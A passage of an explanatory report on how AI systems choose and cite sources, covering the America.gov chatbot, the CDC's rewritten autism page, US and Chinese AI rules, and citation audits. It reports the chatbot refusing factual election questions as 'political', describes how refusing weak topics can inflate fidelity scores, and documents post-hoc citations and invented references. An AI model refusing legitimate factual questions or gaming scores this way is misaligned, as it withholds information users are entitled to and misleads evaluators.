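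Many of the answers describe what official sources contain instead of stating a fact. They resemble the "According to *P*, *s*" sentences that Rashkin and colleagues used to test attribution. This careful wording can mean either that the records contradict a claim or that they do not mention it. For example, when a user asked whether Mexico had paid for the border wall, the chatbot answered that no official US record showed such a payment. The missing record is good evidence in that case, because the US government would normally record a payment of that size. It would be much weaker evidence about something that federal agencies do not track.

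Official sources can also disagree. The chatbot called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the department as the Department of War. A user could find either name in a federal document, so limiting a chatbot to official sources does not always determine which answer it should give.

### Refusals and reversals

The refusals started while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The House had impeached him twice, and a New York jury had convicted him in 2024.

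That afternoon, the chatbot refused Legum's question about grocery prices, which it had answered in the morning. But at about the same time, it answered lawyer Marc Elias's questions about Trump's attacks on elections, according to *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies*, published by Democracy Docket, the voting rights news site Elias founded. By the evening, the chatbot was answering questions like Legum's again.

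*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes a test by several Axios journalists on 30 September, which also had mixed results. At about 9:15 a.m., the chatbot told Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It gave similar replies about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and about Barack Obama's birthplace, although it had answered both questions the day before. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the 2020 result, 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time Axios published the story that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers similar to the original ones.

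The chatbot kept answering questions about some of Trump's other claims. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), on 30 September it refused a question about election fraud but said that official price data did not support Trump's claim of the "worst inflation" ever under Biden.

The chatbot still gave its original answers on the election on 2 October. Bruce (2026), in *We now have a website to navigate questions about our government*, asked whether Biden had won, and the chatbot cited the National Archives for the same count of 306 to 232. It added that official records did not show fraud that changed the outcome.

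The sources almost certainly stayed the same throughout, but the chatbot answered only some of the time. The election result had been public for years, yet on the morning of 30 September the chatbot gave it to one journalist and not to another.

### What could explain the changes

The White House did not explain the refusals, saying only that it would keep updating America.gov to provide accurate and reliable federal information. The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's restrictions, and the chatbot refused to reveal its instructions.

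Officials may have changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives with every question. The best evidence for this is the timing, since the refusals began during the launch event, soon after the chatbot had embarrassed the president. They also covered several subjects at once. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that probability might explain the differences, but that the restrictions could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

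David Nesting, a former senior technology official at the federal personnel office, described more innocent explanations. A language model chooses its words partly at random. If its instructions are to avoid politics, a question about an election result may be a borderline case, which the model may answer one time and refuse the next. Gemini and Grok may also differ in which questions they treat as political, so the result could depend on which model handles the question.

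The site also stores, or caches, some answers for up to two hours, which could make a random refusal look deliberate. Suppose the model has an even chance of refusing a question and refuses at 9 a.m. If the site stores that refusal, it may repeat it to other people who ask before 11 a.m., so ten identical refusals may come from a single random choice.

None of these explanations alone accounts for all the responses. A new instruction that applied to everyone should not have produced an answer in Arkansas and refusals in New Jersey on the same morning. Stored answers from Tuesday would have expired overnight, so they cannot explain the difference. Chance alone does not easily explain why the refusals began during the launch and on several subjects. Officials may have made the instructions stricter on Tuesday, after which chance or the choice of model determined which borderline questions were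 answered. They may also have loosened the instructions by Wednesday afternoon.

The wording of a question mattered too. A journalist in Florida asked who won the election, then asked what federal sources said about who won, and got different responses. Most of the published tests used one or two attempts with different wording, so they can't separate these causes. A better test would have asked the site the same questions every few minutes, from several places, and counted the refusals. A dated copy of the instructions would settle the matter more directly.

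### Scope rules

A *scope rule* is an instruction about which questions a system should answer from its sources and which it should refuse. America.gov had such rules from the start. When Scribner asked how to invest in a child's future, one of the site's own suggested questions, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some common options, including the government's Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children.

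A government service has good reasons for scope rules. People visit it to renew a passport or find a benefit, and an error about a political dispute would carry the government's authority. A chatbot that praised or criticised candidates would also be using public money to campaign.

However, an election result is an official record, and reporting it is not commentary. The chatbot had already answered a question about a third term by stating what the Constitution says and adding that it was not giving legal advice. It could likewise have reported the count from the National Archives without commenting on it.

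A rule against "political questions" is also hard to apply consistently. The president has claimed that fraud changed an election and that inflation was the worst ever, and official records can show whether each claim is true. On 30 September, the chatbot refused to answer a question about the first claim but answered one about the second. If the rule is secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether the difference was intended.

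#### Why a fidelity score can miss a refusal

Fidelity counts only the statements a system makes, so a system can refuse many questions without lowering its score.

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions that official sources can answer. The chatbot answers all of them and matches the sources on 96, for a fidelity of 96%. A new scope rule then makes it refuse ten questions about elections and impeachments that it had answered correctly. It now matches the sources on 86 of 90 answers, so its fidelity falls only to 95.6%, even though users get ten fewer correct answers.

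If the ten refused questions had included all four that the chatbot got wrong, its fidelity would have risen to 100%. A chatbot's operator can therefore raise its score without changing the sources, by making it refuse questions on subjects where it does badly.

Coverage does not reveal the problem either, because it measures whether the reference set contains an answer, and the National Archives still has one. An evaluator would have to report separately how many questions the system answered. SimpleQA's headline score partly reflects that number, and the example chatbot's score would fall from 96 to about 91 after the new rule.

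The first published assessment of America.gov focused on the answers the chatbot gave. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, said they were generally based on evidence and government records, even where the records contradicted the administration. That was a favourable result for the first day, but a score based only on answers would have been just as high after the chatbot began refusing questions.

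### When the source itself changes

A government can also change a chatbot's answers by rewriting the pages the chatbot relies on. Ten months before America.gov opened, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, rewrote its page on autism and vaccines.

On its old page, the CDC told parents that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, it replaced this with the statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

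The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk. It explained in a note at the bottom that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician. Before voting to confirm Kennedy in February 2025, Cassidy had obtained a commitment that the CDC would not remove such statements from its website. After the rewrite, Cassidy said publicly that childhood vaccines do not cause autism and that any statement to the contrary was wrong.

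#### The evidence

Vaccines do not cause autism, and no scientific discovery in November 2025 gave the CDC a reason to change its position. The modern controversy began with a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. Researchers have since compared very large groups of children.

One of the best-known studies, published by Anders Hviid and colleagues in 2019, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark. About 1% received an autism diagnosis. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were diagnosed at a rate 7% lower than those who had not. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 15% lower to 2% higher.

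At the upper end of that range, the autism rate would be 2% higher. With about 1% of children diagnosed, that would mean roughly two more diagnoses among 10,000 children. A large study can show that any effect must be very small, but no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. Requiring studies to rule out a link would therefore make it impossible to say that any food or medicine does not cause autism.

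Researchers have studied MMR much more than some vaccines given in the first months of life, which is the best argument for the new wording. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But a lack of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes harm, and the Institute also found that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between autism and MMR.

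In 2025 a Danish team that included Hviid studied aluminium, which several infant vaccines contain in small amounts. Among about 1.2 million children, those who had received more aluminium from vaccines did not have a higher risk of autism. In December 2025, after the CDC's change, a World Health Organization committee reviewed the recent studies and again found no causal link between vaccines and autism.

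#### Where doctors turned instead

Many doctors and health departments stopped treating the CDC as their main reference on childhood vaccines. In January 2026, the CDC began recommending that every child be vaccinated against fewer diseases than before. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the largest professional body for US pediatricians, published its own schedule that month, keeping the broader recommendations.

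California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, which had formed an alliance in 2025 to issue joint vaccine advice, recommended the academy's schedule, as did other states. By 2026, those states therefore had two plausible but conflicting official references for scoring a chatbot on childhood vaccines.

A rule that admits only federal sources would exclude the academy and the state health departments, even though state law determines which vaccines children need for school. The rule is easy to apply, but it keeps out the organisations best placed to contradict a federal agency when it is wrong.

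### One answer scored on two days

Suppose a model answers a parent's question with "Vaccines do not cause autism." An evaluator scores this answer against the CDC's page on 18 November 2025 and again on 20 November, with no change to the model or its answer.

On 18 November the page supports the answer, so it passes. On 20 November the result depends on how the evaluator reads the page:

- An evaluator who relies on the heading will pass the answer, because the words are identical.
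- An evaluator who relies on the text below, and treats every unsupported claim as an error, as FActScore does, will fail it.
- An evaluator who penalises only contradictions could decide that the page no longer takes a position. The question would then drop out of the score, and coverage would fall.

The same true sentence can therefore be marked right, marked wrong or left unscored, depending on a rule that most readers of the final score will never see. Automated checkers may be especially inconsistent here, because many search for a short relevant passage and judge the answer against it alone. The result could depend on whether the search returns the heading or the paragraph beneath it.

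The answer's accuracy does not change, and the formula from the discussion of fidelity and accuracy gives the same result. On this one question, the old page was right and the model agreed with it, so *a* and *f* were both 1. If the evaluator uses the new text, both fall to 0. The model does not repeat an error from the source on either day, so *x* is 0 and accuracy, 1 + *f* − *a* − 2*x*, is 1 both times.

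#### How the change could reverse a ranking

A single answer matters little in a large test, but one page may supply the answers to several questions. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark scores 200 health questions against the CDC's website, and five of them depend on the autism page. Model A always answers that vaccines do not cause autism, while Model B answers that the question is still open. The evaluator takes the reference answers for those five questions from the page's main text. The CDC's answers to the other 195 are correct and don't change.

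| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the other 195 questions | 186 | 184 |
| Fidelity on 18 November | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| Fidelity on 20 November | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on both days | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Model B moves into first place overnight without improving. A company that wanted the highest score would now have a reason to train its model to express doubt about vaccines.

The benchmark's designers could prevent this by using one saved copy of the CDC's website for every test. But agencies also change their pages for good reasons, such as a new vaccine or a changed dose, so the saved copy would gradually go out of date. Somebody would have to decide which revisions to accept, and that person would have as much influence on the score as the agency.

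America.gov can't avoid the problem as easily, because its purpose is to give current official information, so it should normally follow an agency's latest page. Federal rules add more requirements for the AI that agencies buy, but the agencies still write the pages.

### Testing chatbots on health questions

The problem with the CDC's page matters for America.gov because the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He said it could contradict officials who tell people to defer to experts. But America.gov's answers to patients will come mainly from Kennedy's department.

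In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, found that it got some things right and others wrong.

A wrong answer on such a test may occur because the chatbot misreported an accurate page, which its developers can fix, or because the page itself is wrong, which only the agency can correct. To tell the two apart, a tester has to compare each answer with both the page it cites and medical evidence from outside the government.

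Some federal health pages do not support the administration's claims. At an event with Kennedy in August 2026, Trump said that the United States required "72 jabs" for children. America.gov answered that the country did not require 72 shots and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians. It also cited CDC material on protecting children from 14 diseases before age two, and explained that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. America.gov can therefore give a sound answer to one vaccine question even if the federal page on another is unsound.

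#### Chatbots that can use other sources

General-purpose chatbots can draw on medical journals and foreign health agencies, but this does not guarantee good answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) summarises an audit in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested five chatbots, including earlier versions of Gemini and Grok, in February 2025. The team asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five subjects, and two experts rated the 250 answers. The experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

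Vaccines were among the subjects the chatbots handled better, but the experts still considered 11 of the 50 vaccine answers (22%) problematic, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Many of their references were incomplete or invented, which is an argument for a system like America.gov that links each answer to an existing page.

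The audit used prompts that were likely to produce misinformation, so its figures do not describe ordinary use, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It also took place before the CDC changed its page on autism in November 2025. In February 2025, a tester would have reached the same verdict on an answer about autism using either medical experts or the CDC's page, but after the change, the verdict would have depended on which source the tester chose.

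*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test that the University of Pennsylvania's behavioural economics centre published in October. ChatGPT strongly recommended the measles vaccine and answered that the best available evidence shows it does not cause autism. When the testers asked for papers on the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT offered to separate those that documented real side effects from those that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but then failed to list any papers.

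ChatGPT cited the CDC for the two-dose recommendation, but its answer on autism agreed with the medical evidence rather than the agency's rewritten text. If the whole CDC website were treated as one reference, the first answer would count as correct and the second as an error. A body that designates sources could avoid this by approving individual pages instead of whole agencies, but it would then need its own medical experts to review them.

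The centre did not compare ChatGPT's answers before and after the CDC's change, and no such comparison seems to have been published for any major chatbot. Researchers with saved answers from before 19 November 2025 could still make one by asking the same questions again and scoring both sets of answers against both versions of the page. This would show how much of any change in score came from the model and how much from the source.

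## Government rules on what AI systems must treat as true

Governments also make rules for the models that private companies build. In the United States, companies that sell language models to the federal government must try to make them truthful, but there is no official list of sources for deciding what counts as true. China regulates the sources used in training and requires companies to test a model's answers before offering it to the public.

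### The American standard

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, justifies the American rule on the grounds that ideological biases built into AI models can distort their output. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive of these ideologies. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Such pictures are plainly inaccurate, but the order also covers questions that are much harder to settle.

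The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

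These principles apply only to models the government buys, so a company may sell a different model to everyone else. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's explanation that the government should hesitate to regulate private products but must not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

#### What a vendor has to disclose

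On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum telling agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the same principles to them. It lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

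Agencies must ask every vendor for:

- its policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and the benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that needs more information can request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, details of its content filters, and a list of any changes made to comply with the rules of another government, such as a US state or a foreign country. It can also ask for the system prompt, including any instructions on what to do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Such instructions might have explained why America.gov refused questions about the 2020 election. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) where possible.

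#### Who judges a breach

Neither the order nor the memo names a reference set. "Reliable information" could mean an encyclopedia, a federal website or the medical literature. Each agency must let its employees report bad answers, and it then decides whether an answer broke the principles. If the vendor refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

Suppose a model tells employees at two agencies that vaccines do not cause autism, and someone at each agency reports the answer for failing to acknowledge uncertainty. The first agency upholds the complaint based on the CDC's rewritten page, while the second dismisses it based on the large studies of children. The second agency is right about the science, but the memo does not require the first to reach the same conclusion.

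One practical reason to leave the sources open is that federal employees use language models for work as different as tax law and weather forecasting, so a single list would be long and soon out of date. The memo lets agencies adapt the principles to the task. It suggests, for instance, that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

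Critics think the standard is too vague. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site *Lawfare*, objected that vendors are allowed to evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Self-evaluation also lets a vendor choose the reference set, so a company whose model does well on one factual benchmark and badly on another can put the better score on its model card.

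#### The contract clause of October 2026

The GSA, which runs America.gov, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. Its June draft allowed the government to run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the government had to reveal a benchmark only if it took action against a contractor for biased AI.

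Keeping the test questions secret stops a vendor from training its model on them, but also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. Outsiders have found many such mistakes in published benchmarks, including SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft GSA clause, and its "unbiased AI principles" were among the main complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly drops that phrase and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty.

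A single false answer therefore does not necessarily break the contract. The companies obtained a weaker duty, but the government kept its right to test a model for "truthfulness", bias and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's answers significantly less truthful. To notice such a change, a company has to score the model against reference facts before and after it. An update might raise a model's score on an encyclopedia-based test and lower it on a medical one.

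The GSA said the revisions reflected industry comments and clarified what contractors must do. It planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract over a model's truthfulness, so the clause's wording is the best evidence so far of how the government will apply the standard.

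### State laws and "truthful outputs"

On the day the budget office issued its memo, Trump signed another order, this one aimed at state AI laws. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. That wording implies a model's outputs are truthful before a state requires changes to them.

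The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. The argument has three steps:

1. Consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truthful and accurate answers.
2. A company that steers the answers towards a different goal without telling its customers is likely to deceive them, which federal law prohibits.
3. If a state law requires such steering, it conflicts with federal law and gives way to the extent of the conflict.

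The FTC's proposal treats deliberate steering separately from hallucinations, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. A company can also avoid the charge with adequate disclaimers, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The FTC would therefore mainly consider a company's intent and what it told customers. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would go further by also covering careless errors.

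When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it used Colorado as its example, saying the state's AI law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" for ideological ends. Colorado's original law was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, mainly about disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that, according to the FTC, federal law may override even the new version.

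A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers value accurate answers but rejected the idea that models start out unbiased. They argued that removing unlawful bias can be part of making a model work properly.

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 80% of applicants from one neighbourhood will repay their loans, and the lender raises the figure to 88% to comply with a state law. The change makes the prediction more accurate if 88% of them repay, but less accurate if 80% do. Nobody can tell which figure was "truthful" until the loans fall due, and the lender will never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

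The legal argument has also drawn criticism. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, said it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both the state and the FTC. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that state laws raise free speech problems, but urged the agency to be cautious about its own powers.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected more broadly in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Under the proposal, a company could avoid the charge of deception by openly describing its model's political aims, which partly answers this objection. But the FTC would usually need some idea of the undistorted answer to prove that another company had secretly distorted it.

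The public had until 31 July to comment. Even a final policy statement would only set out how the FTC reads existing law, and the courts could disagree.

### China's control of training sources

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Their stated purpose is to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or to tools that a company uses only internally.

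Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not produce content that the law prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, content that damages the country's image, and false and harmful information. A draft from April 2023 would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. The final version weakened this and calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, much as the GSA moved to "reasonable efforts".

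A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, providers had completed this process for 346 services. Since 1 November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out what the assessment should cover. The standard is formally voluntary, but it is the obvious guide for companies seeking approval. It developed from a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024.

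#### How a source gets excluded

A provider checks its training data in stages:

1. Before collecting data from a source, take a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, do not collect from that source.
2. Check the data again after collecting it. If more than 5% is illegal or harmful, do not use that source for training.
3. Filter what remains with keywords, software classifiers and human checks.
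4. Have people inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, of which at least 96% must pass. Also check at least 10% of the collection with software, with a pass rate of at least 98%.

"Illegal or harmful" refers to 20 kinds of content listed in earlier internet rules. They include rumours that disrupt social order, but also content that damages the nation's honour or denies the deeds of its heroes and martyrs.

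Suppose a provider samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news site, and 60 of them criticise the Communist Party in ways the rules prohibit. The site fails at 6%, so the provider can't use any of it, including the other 940 pages, which are about sport, business and the weather. A second site has wrong dates on 60 of its 1,000 pages but passes because it contains nothing the rules prohibit.

This works like a credibility rating, except that the provider judges mainly whether a source's content is lawful, not whether it is accurate.

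#### The test questions

The provider must also build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Only two of these risks are mainly about inaccurate or unhelpful answers, and both concern sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right questions.

| Test | Minimum number of questions drawn | Pass mark |
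|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, geography and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by avoiding talk of China. In effect, the standard sets a numerical limit on how often a model may refuse questions about such subjects. The US government has published no such limit for America.gov.

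The provider writes the questions, and its own staff or an outside assessor decides whether each answer is acceptable. The standard does not contain the expected answers. Officials then test the model themselves, and providers have to guess what they will accept. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials asked companies' models batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. One company failed without a clear explanation and spent months adjusting its model before it passed.

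#### Criticism and evidence from 2026

The main criticism is that these rules extend political censorship to chatbots. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested this in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in early 2026. They put 145 politically sensitive questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models each refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%.

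Some of the answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from these rules. China censored its internet long before 2023, so the Chinese text available for training already left out a great deal. The models in the study also have newer versions. Still, if providers were following the rules, one would expect the large difference in refusals that the study found.

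The Chinese government presents the measures as a balance between development and security, and as existing law applied to a new technology. The limit on refusals partly supports that account, because it makes providers answer more questions than they otherwise might. But it does not make the answers true, since a model can pass by repeating the official version of an event.

### Where each system sends a dispute

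In June 1989, Chinese soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, while clearing protesters from Beijing. A source that describes the killings at length may fail the 5% check, and a provider would probably add questions about them to its refusal bank. Both decisions come before any user asks. A student in Shanghai who gets a refusal or a vague answer cannot see which sources the provider left out or ask anyone to restore them.

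Under the American rule, officials and vendors dispute an answer after the model has given it. If an official decides that an answer broke the contract, the vendor can defend the answer with evidence, and it can challenge a termination before a board of contract appeals or in federal court. The vendor would have less to challenge if the agency stopped using the model without terminating the contract, as the new clause allows.

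A vendor that does not know which sources an official will trust has a reason to guess. The safest model to sell might be one that hedges on any subject the current administration disputes, even where the evidence is clear. This incentive is much stronger under the Chinese rules, because a provider that guesses wrong can lose access to the whole public market. An American company would lose a federal customer but could still sell the same model to everyone else.

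The American standard could also let the government control the sources without any change to the standard's text. The federal government already publishes thousands of pages of official information, and a new administration can rewrite them. If agencies began to treat those pages as the memo's "reliable information", the government would both write the reference set and judge whether a vendor's model agreed with it.

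## How the choice of sources can be audited

Even when a company or agency publishes little about how it chose sources for an AI model, outsiders can learn a good deal by checking the model's citations, reading its instructions, and scoring its answers against other sources. They can also change the name attached to a text and see whether the model judges it differently. If the company or agency keeps records of its decisions, outsiders can check those too.

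### Citation audits

Many AI systems now search the web and link to the pages they cite. An auditor can check whether a system names the right source, whether that source supports the answer, and which outlets the system cites most.

#### Does the system name the right source?

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the test. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They used only excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

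Nolan (2025) reports in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. TechSpot reports that of the 96 answers it gave, 16 were completely correct, 14 partly correct and 66 completely wrong. The completely wrong answers make up 69% of its answers but 33% of the queries it received, so an audit should include both figures.

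The Tow Center knew the right answers because its researchers had copied the excerpts themselves. But few people use a chatbot to identify a passage they have already found, so these error rates do not describe ordinary use. Newer versions have since replaced the tools it tested.

#### Does the source support the answer?

An auditor can use the attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues to check whether each linked source supports the claim it is cited for. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of models with web access, and clinicians validated the audit's results. Even for a top system, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual claims, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

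#### Which outlets does the system favour?

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, counted 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models gave to real users between March and May 2025. Of these, 9% led to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters received 22.8%. The top 20's share was 31.9% at Google and 28.5% at Perplexity.

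Right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of any company's news citations, while left-leaning ones received 14.5% of OpenAI's and 23.6% of Perplexity's. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets. Yang concluded that all three companies' models lean left in the news they cite.

Aral and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their comparison, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results linked to fewer left-leaning sources, and more right-leaning and centrist ones, than its ordinary search results did.

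Both findings can be true because the baselines differ. Suppose ordinary search results are 30% left-leaning and 5% right-leaning, while the AI answers are 25% and 8%. The AI answers lean left, but less than the search results do. The two teams also studied different products. Yang rated outlets using the voter registrations of people who shared them on Twitter, and Aral and colleagues used MBFC's ratings.

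A third possible baseline is what the public reads. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, used a standard index of market concentration to compare AI systems' citations with visits to news sites. In the median country, Grok's citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as visits and Gemini's 2.08 times, with three other systems in between. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because an AI answer has room for only a few sources.

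The sources a system cites also depend on the language of the question. In a smaller dataset, questions in Russian produced about five times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. An auditor who tests a system only in English would miss this difference.

Auditors can learn as much from the outlets an AI tool never cites as from those it cites often. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested four AI tools on UK news. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the country's most popular and trusted news outlet. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but Perplexity still cited it widely, according to Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). In Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined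 287 web-search-based answers from a public AI service, and none cited the national broadcaster, RÚV.

A citation count doesn't show why such a gap exists. The publisher may have blocked the system, the search engine may have ranked the publisher's pages low, or the model may not have selected them. Nielsen (2026) notes in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* that the IPPR test also used only 100 invented queries.

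#### Repeating the audit

An audit can soon be out of date. In November 2026, Crowe reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by as much as 90%, although the publishers' Google rankings were stable.

Auditors can detect unannounced rule changes by asking the same questions again. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025. Google answered 1% of the Covid queries with an AI Overview in 2024 and 66% in 2025, a much larger increase than for other health questions. Google had apparently relaxed a limit on which queries get AI Overviews without announcing it. The researchers connect this with the executive order on online speech that Trump signed in January 2025, between the two rounds of searches. However, two measurements a year apart cannot show when Google made the change, or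 why.

#### Why a cited source may not have shaped the answer

A model can answer from what it learned in training and then look for a page to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. For example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a page that confirms it, or one about Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the word "Berlin". The first citation is correct, but neither page affected the answer.

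Wallat and colleagues devised a way to detect this:

1. Give the model a question and five passages, and record which passage it cites for each statement.
2. Copy a few words from one of its statements into a passage it did not cite for that statement.
3. Ask the question again and see whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

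On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the model's citations moved in this way. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, but they tested a different model and counted only answers in which the copied words appeared again.

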